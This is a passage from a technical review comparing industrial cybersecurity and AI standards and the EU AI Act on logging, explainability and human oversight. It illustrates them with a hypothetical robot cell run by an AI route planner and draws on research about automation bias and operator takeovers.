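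The government guidance advises plants to define the responsibilities of data owners, model developers and users before an incident, to avoid disputes afterwards. It also says that vendors should tell customers about signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that operators should control when its AI features are on. For the cell, this would mean a contract that requires the planner's supplier to report, for instance, that the software sometimes ignores a closed machine.

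The agencies' strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. In this guidance, "safety" always means functional safety. A language model that only chooses between assessed routes is arguably not making a safety decision, because the interlocked door protects the worker whichever route the model chooses. The model is making a safety decision if the plant relies on it to keep the robot away from the worker. The agencies expect plants to use language models mainly in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant.

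They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. An advisory planner fits this well, but automatic replanning by a planner outside the control network does not, because the planner's commands have to come back in. A broker inside the network that accepts only assessed transfers would be a sensible compromise.

### Two kinds of fallback

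Part 3-3 requires a fallback and the guidance recommends one, but for different problems. Under part 3-3, if a system cannot continue normal operation during an attack, it must be able to cut power to its outputs, hold their last good value or set them to a fixed value. The owner has to choose carefully. If an output controls the robot's speed, holding the last value keeps the arm moving, and cutting the power can let it sink. For the tank's heater, the right fixed value is usually "off", while holding the last value might keep heating a flammable mixture.

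CISA and its partners are more concerned with an AI system that fails or performs badly. They say plants should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation, and include ways to bypass the AI in their safety and incident procedures. The cell could keep a fixed program for the route by drill and switch to it if, say, the planner proposes three forbidden transfers in an hour. This fallback does not help when the drill is broken, so someone then has to plan the work by hand. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to do so.

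### How the two texts compare

| | IEC 62443, part 3-3 | Guidance by CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's identity | Its own from level 3 | Its own in every plant |
| Human decisions | Access rights, with dual approval at level 4 | A person in the loop for critical actions |
| Audit record | Source, time, event and result | Also the AI's inputs and outputs |
| Reasons for a decision | No heading in the contents list | Explainable models or tools where possible |
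| Fallback | Predetermined outputs during an attack | Conventional or manual control when the AI fails |

The guidance covers more of what matters for a planner, but part 3-3 is easier to enforce. An assessor can test whether a system requires two approvals, whereas "adequate transparency" for operators is a matter of judgement. A contract or law can also make part 3-3 binding, while the guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal obligations.

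Even basic security is often voluntary. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an industry coalition asked CISA for binding rules on the operational technology of US federal agencies. The coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none. If the planner's account were protected that poorly, an intruder could use it to send the robot to the milling machine, and the audit record would wrongly attribute the command to the planner.

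## Explainability, transparency and logging in general AI standards

An audit record under the security standards shows that the planner sent the housing to the milling machine at 09:14:32, but not why. Some AI standards that apply to any sector come closer to addressing the reasons for such a decision. They cover explanations of a system's behaviour, information about the system and logs of its operation. Most define terms or list methods, and the two with detailed logging requirements are still drafts.

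### Two kinds of reason in ISO/IEC TS 6254

ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for an AI system's behaviour. Because this depends on the audience, an AI planner can be explainable to the engineer who wrote its model but not to an operator. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a move to the milling machine, while a global explanation covers how the system generally decides, for example that it takes the fastest available route.

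The "reasons" can be rationales or justifications. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the same option, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the planner chooses milling over drilling because an engineer changed its goal, and the drill also happens to be overheating. "The drill is overheating" would justify the choice without being the planner's rationale, and it could still count as an explanation under TS 6254. For end users, TS 6254 allows explanations that favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Such an explanation may be enough for an operator deciding whether to accept a plan, but it would mislead an investigator. Buyers who want the planner's actual reasons should ask specifically for rationales.

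The purpose of an explanation depends on who receives it.

| Recipient | Purpose in TS 6254 | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| User | Decide how much to rely on the system; justify their own actions | The operator decides whether to accept the milling route, and can later tell the supervisor why |
| Developer | Find and fix errors | The supplier discovers that the planner's model leaves out the worker |
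| Service provider | Demonstrate compliance with the law | The supplier shows an inspector how the planner chooses routes |
| Policy maker | Learn what explanation methods can and cannot do | A regulator decides whether to demand explanations from planners |

TS 6254 also lists reassurance as a typical aim of users, who want to know that the system's decisions are appropriate and will not cause harm. But the example planner's plan is dangerous, so a good explanation should worry the operator rather than reassure them.

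### Explanation methods and how to test them

TS 6254 divides the technical methods into four classes.

| Class | What it includes | Possible use in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis; removing parts of a system to see what changes | Delete the milling machine from the model and compare the plans |
| Post hoc interpretation | Analysis of a finished model, locally or globally | Estimate how much a temperature reading contributed to a learned planner's choice |
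| Inherently interpretable components | Readable models and models with explicit knowledge | Read the rule that milling requires a free machine |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Processing in several steps; a rationale as an additional output | Have the planner output "drill unavailable" together with its plan |

An explicit-model planner fits the third class best, but TS 6254 requires an interpretable model to be intelligible as well as accessible, and notes that a structure of millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible. A written description of 5,000 production steps might also fail this requirement, even if each step were clear.

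Developers evaluate the explanations during verification and validation, when they also test the rest of the system. TS 6254 defines two properties that they can test. Behavioural accuracy is how well the decisions people would expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the system's output by applying the stated criteria in their heads. A supplier could give engineers the rule "the planner takes the fastest free route" and ask them to predict its choice in 50 situations. If the planner follows the rule in 48 of them, the rule's behavioural accuracy is 96%. If the engineers predict only 35 choices correctly, most of their errors occur because the rule is hard to apply. Perfect scores on both properties would not make the plans safe, because neither the rule nor the planner takes the worker into account.

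TS 6254 describes methods for explainability and gives guidance on when they apply. It does not set a level of explainability that a product has to reach, so a supplier could hardly breach it by selling a planner that explains nothing, and a contract that merely cites it gives the buyer little. The buyer has to specify who the explanations are for, which decisions need them, what kind of reasons they should give and how they will be tested.

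### Transparency information and graded levels

The transparency standard ISO/IEC 12792 has a higher formal status, but it too is mainly a vocabulary. Its European adoption, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), sorts information into four levels: the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The system level is the most useful for a plant. It includes intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, human factors and configuration management. For the example planner, an accurate entry under functional limitations would be "the model does not represent people". If the risk assessors read it, this entry could prevent more harm than a long explanation of each plan.

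The standard does not require every supplier to write that line. Its elements are useful in at least some cases, and organisations can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. They may have good reasons to withhold some information, such as proprietary source code. Documentation can also be modular. A supplier that builds a planner on someone else's language model can refer to the model maker's documents for the model and write its own for the planner, including the uses it rules out.

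The definition of transparency varies between standards. The AI vocabulary standard refers to appropriate information being "made available", which ISO/IEC TS 6254 changed to "communicated". The difference matters on a factory floor because a manual in a locked office might meet the first definition but would not warn the worker at the milling machine.

IEEE 7001-2021 grades transparency in levels, so a buyer can require a certain level and an assessor can test whether the product reaches it. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, analysed a draft of the standard for the European Commission's research service. They found its guidance on recording decisions, intermediate states and internal events valuable for investigating incidents. They were more sceptical of the highest levels, which require systems to explain their decisions, because such explanations may be difficult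 to produce or depend on experimental methods. In their view, the EU's proposed AI law did not strictly require those levels, and European standards should prefer mature, robust methods. That preference is reasonable for AI in general, but it may be too cautious for an explicit-model planner, whose decisions are easier to trace than those of a neural network.

### Articles 12 and 13 of the AI Act

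The EU's AI Act prompted much of the European work on these standards. Its strictest technical duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and to a lesser degree on the deployer, which uses it. In the cell, the provider would be the planner's supplier and the deployer would be the plant.

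Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German technical association, lists the three purposes of the logs: detecting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after its sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Where applicable, these instructions describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This arguably stops short of a duty to explain each decision, because a provider could comply with clear documentation and an output that is easy to read. (Article 14 adds human oversight,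 and how far any of these duties reach factory machinery depends on the EU's machinery law.)

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the EU postponed them partly because the standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the act, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

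### The two logging drafts

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to provide the technical basis for logging in any AI system, and prEN 18229-1 is meant to connect it to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds a mapping to the Act, and that this mapping can create a presumption of conformity.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
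|---|---|---|
| Latest recorded stage | Final draft, reached in spring 2026 | Public enquiry, since 28 May 2026 |
| Planned European publication | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| Main content | What a log contains, what triggers an entry, storage and access | Which events a provider must log for the AI Act, and how traceable the system must be |

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the enquiry draft that preceded the final draft, lists the usual parts of a log entry: a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity. Its examples of events include a person overriding the system. Normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger an entry. The technical documentation must both justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and specify interactions with human controllers.

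The choice of events to log depends on risk, which is sensible because logging costs money and can slow a system down. But the log can then miss what the risk assessment missed. If the assessors never thought of the worker at the milling machine, nobody has a reason to record the state of the light curtain there, and an investigator will lack that data after an accident. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

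That draft also requires the provider to ensure that, if a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A few weeks might be enough for a crushed hand, but the period could be many years for a worker who inhaled solvent vapour from the cleaning tank.

Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. In the cell, this would cover a robot's failure to report its arrival at the milling machine.

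Neither draft focuses mainly on why the example planner chose milling. For the purposes of Article 12, CEN-CENELEC define traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The planner could meet both criteria, since the approved version ran and planned a route for a housing as intended, but the log might still contain nothing about the options it rejected.

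### A record for one replanning event

The plant can ask for more than the drafts require. The following record of the drill failure uses invented details. Waiting for the drill would have taken the usual 14 minutes plus 90 for the repair.

| Part of the record | Entry | Basis in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 09:13:05, drill fault reported by the drill's controller; milling machine free; housing at the raw stock | Sensor and input data |
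| Versions and goal | Planner 3.4; cell model 12; list of assessed transfers 5; goal: shortest time | Traceability to the version on the market |
| Alternatives | Milling, 17 minutes; waiting for the drill, 104 minutes | None among the listed contents of a log |
| Chosen plan | 09:13:40, milling, then washing and inspection | Outputs and decisions |
| Approver | Operator 7, shown the plan at 09:13:40, accepted it at 09:14:20 | Human oversight as a trigger; user identity where privacy permits |
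| Outcome | Transfer ordered at 09:14:32; light curtain stopped the robot for 2 minutes 10 seconds; housing finished at 09:33:42 | Linked entries about related events |

An engineer should read the last line first. The housing took 19 minutes 10 seconds instead of 17 minutes because someone was standing at the milling machine. Each such stop counts towards the demand rate the assessors assumed for the light curtain.

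Because the record includes the alternatives, it explains the decision as well as documenting it. An engineer can compare both times against the goal to see why the planner chose milling. They can also see which options the planner did not evaluate, such as asking the worker to step away first.

Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. The fault and the new plan are 35 seconds apart, so if the drill controller's clock is a minute fast, the planner will seem to have abandoned the drill before it failed. The 24970 draft requires the documentation to justify the accuracy of timestamps, and recommends that the order of entries match the order of events.

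Privacy is a more serious objection to such detail than storage. At 20 replans per shift and three shifts a day, the plant creates 21,900 records a year (60 × 365). At 10 kilobytes each, they take up about 220 megabytes, very little compared with camera images. The 40 seconds between display and acceptance help to show whether the operator read the plan, but they are also data about an employee's performance. VDE notes that under the 24970 draft, governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs.

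### What explanations did for factory inspectors

These texts are based on the assumption that people make better decisions when they receive explanations. The best factory evidence for this is now several years old. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about 10 seconds for each. An AI system gave every board a quality score. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap highlighting suspicious areas of the board. The workers made 9,600 assessments, equivalent to 48 people judging all 200 images.

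Heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of good boards that they approved. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% and that the share of defects found rose from 82% to 93%, without any loss of speed.

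The AI alone scored 95.6%, so workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it. Converting the percentages into numbers of boards shows where the heatmap helped.

| | Defects missed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | About 5 | About 8 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | About 2 | About 1 |

With heatmaps, workers rejected fewer good boards than the AI did, probably because they could look at the highlighted spot and see that nothing was wrong. On average, they missed as many defects as the AI. Two missed boards are too few to prove much, but the pattern is plausible because a heatmap helps little where the AI has detected nothing. In the example cell, the danger also comes from a miss, because the planner has not detected the worker.

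The AI system in the experiment was also unusually good, with errors on only 5 of 200 boards. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with radiologists and an AI system that scored 82.2% by itself, the gain from heatmaps was smaller, at 4.7 points. An inspector can also check a heatmap against the picture of the board, while an operator who reads "milling is fastest" would have to check the milling machine.

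### More recent evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports explanations in some contexts. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested them in Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial is expensive. A process engineer might use this method to find the best temperature for a cleaning solution. In the experiment, explanations improved people's performance, understanding and trust without adding to their mental effort, whichever format they received.

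On the factory floor, the content of an explanation probably matters more. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) concludes that common explanation methods produce results that data scientists can interpret but operators can rarely act on. In one of its examples, a fatigue-monitoring system identifies a chest sensor's angular velocity and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A tired worker can't tell from this whether to take a break or swap tasks. By the same logic, "machine availability contributed 0.7 to this plan" is a worse message for the cell's operator than "the drill is broken; keep clear of the milling machine".

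A different concern is that operators who look at components less often have fewer chances to catch the AI's mistakes. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a factory pilot on a kitchen appliance line, which did not test explanations. An AI-supported robot cell cut the time for a quality check from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the component 82% less often. The paper interprets this as a lighter visual workload, which may well be correct. Several operators said they felt less engaged and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI.

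Control rooms show a similar trade-off. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that AI decision support can improve operators' performance and reduce their workload, but that they may become less aware of the situation as they come to depend on it.

### Explanations that increase misplaced trust

Outside factories, researchers have found that explanations can make people trust AI too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that users could question. Users of the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly relied on it too much. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. This is a problem for any standard that treats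 users' confidence as a sign of success.

Fluent explanations seem particularly likely to cause over-reliance on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ordinary-language explanations supporting an AI's prediction had this effect. Readers tended to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, to counter unjustified doubt. A planner could similarly explain a plan at length only after an operator has refused it, though it would need to display warnings every time.

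Some explanations include material that can raise trust but has no bearing on the decision. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, one AI-written explanation about a suspicious area on a circuit board ends with the success figures from Siemens, which are not evidence that this board is defective.

A plant can test whether its planner's explanations help before relying on them. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice, and distinguishes warranted reliance on it from blind reliance. This matters because overall accuracy can hide a dangerous change in how people rely on the AI.

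Suppose operators judge 40 plans, half of them unsafe, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans accepted, of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Unsafe plans refused, of 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, of 40 | 27 | 27 |

The operators are right just as often, but they now accept 11 unsafe plans instead of 5. The worker could lose a hand if they accept an unsafe plan, whereas refusing a safe one only delays production by a few minutes. An acceptance test for explanations should therefore include unsafe plans, some with hazards that the planner's model omits, and set a separate limit on how many unsafe plans the operators accept.

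## Human control and oversight in general AI standards

An operator who recognises an unsafe plan still needs a way to take control before the robot carries it out. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in April 2024, covers the technical side of taking control. Two drafts, ISO/IEC 42105 and prEN 18229-3, deal with the human overseers, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk systems.

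### System states in ISO/IEC TS 8200

Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and can accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a safety controller that halts a robot. ISO/IEC consider controllability important for systems that cannot fully explain their behaviour.

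A state is a stage of operation, such as "robot waiting at the washer with a housing in its gripper". TS 8200 describes states with four terms:

- In a stable state, the system's parameters and observable characteristics stay within a set tolerance for a specified period.
- A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control.
- An unsafe state is any other state, including one that is uncertain.
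- In an out-of-control state, the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because its network connection has failed.

A robot that has stopped with its arm pressing on a worker's hand is stable but not safe. Safety also differs from success, since a parked robot is safe even as orders pile up, and a robot can deliver a housing on time while a worker's hands are in the machine. Counting uncertain states as unsafe is strict but sensible. If the screen cannot show whether the gripper is holding a housing, the operator should assume the worse case.

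ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful for the system's work, last long enough for testing, are observable and can be reached by defined operations. "Waiting for approval", "executing", "held" and "parked" meet these criteria, but the partial plans that a planner considers during its search hardly do. With deep learning, some states may remain unidentified because nobody can determine all of a model's outputs in advance.

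### One handover in the example cell

TS 8200 defines a transfer of control as a change of controller, in which one controller releases a set of control points, such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. By this definition, an operator who accepts a plan has not taken control, because the planner still commands the robot. A handover happens when the planner prompts a person to take over the robot.

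In the following example, which uses invented times, the drill is still broken and the robot is carrying another housing to the milling machine.

| Time | Event | Role in the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The light curtain stops the robot. The planner finds no other permitted route and asks the operator to take over | Request |
| 10:02:20 | The operator reads that the robot has stopped, is holding a housing and cannot enter the occupied milling machine | Observation of the state |
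| 10:02:50 | The operator accepts. The planner releases the movement and gripper commands, and the operator's panel takes them over and confirms this | Transfer of control |
| 10:03:30 | The operator has checked the area, resets the stop and orders the robot to return the housing | Control instruction |
| 10:04:10 | The robot is parked with an empty gripper and has not moved for five seconds | Stable and safe state |

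The handover takes 2 minutes 10 seconds, of which 50 seconds pass before the operator has control. The delay is harmless here because the robot is standing still. If the planner requested help while the robot was moving and 30 seconds from the milling machine, the robot would arrive 20 seconds before the operator took over. The planner would have to request help at least 50 seconds before the robot reached the machine, or stop the robot first. Stopping first is much better because an operator at the far end of the hall may need several minutes to take over.

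The order of events at 10:02:50 also matters. If the planner gives up command before the panel takes it, neither commands the robot, and if the panel takes it first, both do. The robot's controller should therefore hold the robot still until both steps are complete. According to ISO/IEC, uncertainty during a transfer can exist on both sides. For instance, the operator may not know what the gripper is holding, and the planner may be unable to detect whether the operator has taken over or only closed the message.

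TS 8200 also distinguishes between necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of state. The operator's order should be necessary for the robot to move again but not sufficient, because the area must also be clear. If a change of state fails, the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. The operator needs to know which of these will happen, and what the robot will do if nobody answers the request.

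ISO/IEC's stated aim is to keep a handover within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with as little interruption as possible to either side. The aim includes no specific time limit in seconds, and no single limit would suit both a robot arm and a slowly warming tank.

### Plans that cannot stop midway

The robot can undo its last transfer by returning the housing, but other steps are irreversible. ISO/IEC name material processing and manufacturing as fields in which designers should carefully consider irreversible effects. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists three options for an action already in progress when a person intervenes: the system can abort at once, finish the current step or roll back what it has done. The best option depends on the step.

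| Step in progress | Result of stopping at once | Better option if nobody is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries a housing | The housing stays in the gripper | Roll back by returning the housing |
| The milling machine cuts a hole | A half-finished hole and perhaps a damaged tool | Finish the hole, then stop |
| The tank mixes solvent into water | The solvent is already in the water and may separate from it | Stop adding solvent, switch off the heater and keep stirring |

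If the operator objects 5 minutes into the 9-minute milling operation, letting the machine finish takes another 4 minutes, while stopping it may ruin the housing and waste the first 5 minutes of work.

TS 8200 defines an atomic operation as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. Databases can offer this guarantee because they can discard a half-finished entry, but a milling machine can't, since a power cut may leave a hole partly cut. When a planner requests approval, the screen should therefore mark the last point at which the operator can reverse the decision without loss. In the cell, that point comes just before the cutter touches the metal, about a minute after the robot sets off.

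### Testing controllability

TS 8200 has separate provisions for verification and validation. The verification provisions cover functional and non-functional tests, and two informative annexes give examples of how to document the results.

A functional test of the example cell could order a stop from each of the four states listed above and check that the robot reaches the intended target state. Testers should repeat this with the network cable unplugged, because a lost connection can put the system out of control. A non-functional test could measure how long a handover takes. Validation should show whether handovers work in practice, so the plant would need to use its own operators, at their normal stations and with their normal workload, because a handover that takes 50 seconds for the engineer who designed the screen may take two minutes on a night shift.

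The document also covers retrospective validation. In the cell, this could mean checking the logs of real handovers to see whether operators took over as quickly as in the tests.

### What Article 14 says an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. (Whether a factory's planner is one depends on the machinery law.) Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate,

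- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The first ability should include knowing that the example planner's model leaves out the worker. The fourth includes several powers. The operator can disregard the planner by ignoring its proposal, override it by choosing another route, or reverse its decision by bringing the housing back, although reversal no longer helps once the holes are in the wrong place. For the fifth, the operator needs a button that stops the robot, since one that only stops the planner from making new plans may leave the robot moving.

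Under paragraph 3, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A system that replans automatically near a worker should therefore need stronger measures than one that only displays advice on a screen.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button gives someone causal power over a factory robot, but a broken one is only a "pseudo-option". Self-control includes being able to stay attentive, which may be impossible if the job is too dull.

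Article 14(4) covers power and knowledge well. It touches on self-control by mentioning automation bias, but it does not address intentions. For example, an operator whose bonus depends on output may understand the danger, have a working stop button and still let the robot keep running.

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) point out in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* that earlier EU laws demanded human control without defining it. The AI Act goes much further, but leaves the technical details to standards. Standards bodies agree on these privately and usually charge for the text, whereas legislators adopt laws democratically and anyone can read them for free. Private standard-setting is a reasonable way to settle how a takeover button should work, but a poor way to settle how often an overseer may miss a danger, because that is partly a political question.

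### The two oversight drafts

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 from controllability to human control and monitoring. It applies to all types of organisation and to a system's whole life cycle. The project began in August 2023, and a 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. The German standards body still listed it as a draft at the end of May 2026. The finished text is to be an International Standard, which ranks above a Technical Specification, but its scope is limited to guidance, so it will probably contain no requirements that a supplier could certify against.

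prEN 18229-3 is the companion to the logging draft prEN 18229-1. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary describes a mixture of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has an annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act.

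The draft ties oversight to risk management. Its clauses cover risk scenarios, the time available to react, the choice of measures, and overload and conflict. One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The robot's approach to a worker's hands in the cell is such a case.

Oversight measures fall into three categories, all of which could be used in the cell. In retrospective review, an engineer checks the week's plans on Friday. In alert-triggered intervention, the planner alerts the operator when the drill fails. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the robot as it works. A plant should choose among them based on how much time there is to react, because a Friday review can improve the next week's plans but comes too late to save Monday's housing.

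Further clauses set functional requirements for four interventions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. These requirements closely follow the wording of Article 14. The draft also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it, which goes beyond the Act's wording.

| Text | Status | Requirements or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | Binding requirements for high-risk systems |
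| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published Technical Specification | Has a clause of requirements, but its introduction describes it as primarily guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft International Standard | Guidance |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft European standard; public enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 | Both |

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 can still change in response to comments from the enquiry. Complying with it will create a legal presumption of meeting Article 14 only if the standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

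### How well people supervise automation

All these texts assume that a person with the right information and controls will notice when something is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simulated control rooms for decades and found little support for it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. The researchers excluded one student who did not follow instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the participants, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

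The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| Participants who failed to notice | Only warned | Warned, and had experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| The first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| The second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little, but experiencing a single miss changed people's behaviour. This is awkward for Article 14(4), because everyone in the first group had been made aware of the problem, much as they might be in a training course. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and also found that failures had the stronger effect.

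Experiencing missed alarms did not stop people from following wrong advice. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Most of these participants had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had called up everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed it. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the reverse pattern. People who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

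Operators of the example cell should therefore practise with both kinds of failure. In one exercise, the planner would fail to report a broken drill, and in another it would confidently recommend a dangerous route. The second exercise is probably more important. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* found that, in another process control simulation, an aid that gave wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than one that stopped working.

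These experiments were small, and Bahner and colleagues used students who were new to the task. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. That seems slightly too pessimistic given how much training reduced missed faults in the spacecraft simulation, but it fits the results for wrong advice.

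### More automation, worse takeovers

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more within a stage of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action instead of just analysing information. The meta-analysis then calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between these ranks and people's results. Jamieson and Skraaning have since debated the value of the meta-analysis with other researchers.

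| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails and people take over | −0.34 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. It also reduced workload, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), one of the included studies, showed both performance effects strongly, with correlations of 0.91 for routine performance and −0.82 after a failure.

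The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This finding applies directly to planners, because they select actions. A screen that displays "drill broken, milling machine free" presents an analysis, while one that displays "use the milling machine" presents a selected action, even if the operator still has to approve it. To keep operators capable of taking over, a plant could have the planner list the possible routes with their times and let the operators choose. This is somewhat slower, and the operators may well pick the fastest route anyway.

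Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces. They think simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree, so they prefer to study complex workplaces directly. Their objection applies more strongly to a refinery than to a cell with one robot and three machines. The correlations are a good reason to test takeovers in a real plant, but its owner cannot use them to predict how many will fail.

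*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on people who supervise a partly automated car. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more often, and results conflict on whether their mental workload differs from that of manual driving. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) cites medical research in which people's performance declined as they came to rely on AI. If the same happens in factories, operators may become worse at taking over as they come to rely on automation.

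Vatn and Myklebust also report that standards on human factors for safety-related AI are limited. The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer more clearly to AI and cybersecurity documents, but they describe its treatment of human factors as limited and largely implicit. In the meantime, they suggest ANSI/HFES 400, a US standard with a scale for rating, throughout development, how ready a system is for people to use.

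### Should assessors check features or measure people?

People with good controls can still supervise badly, so the way an assessor tests for compliance matters a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. In the first, an assessor uses a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. In the second, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record how many errors the overseers detect and how often they intervene correctly.

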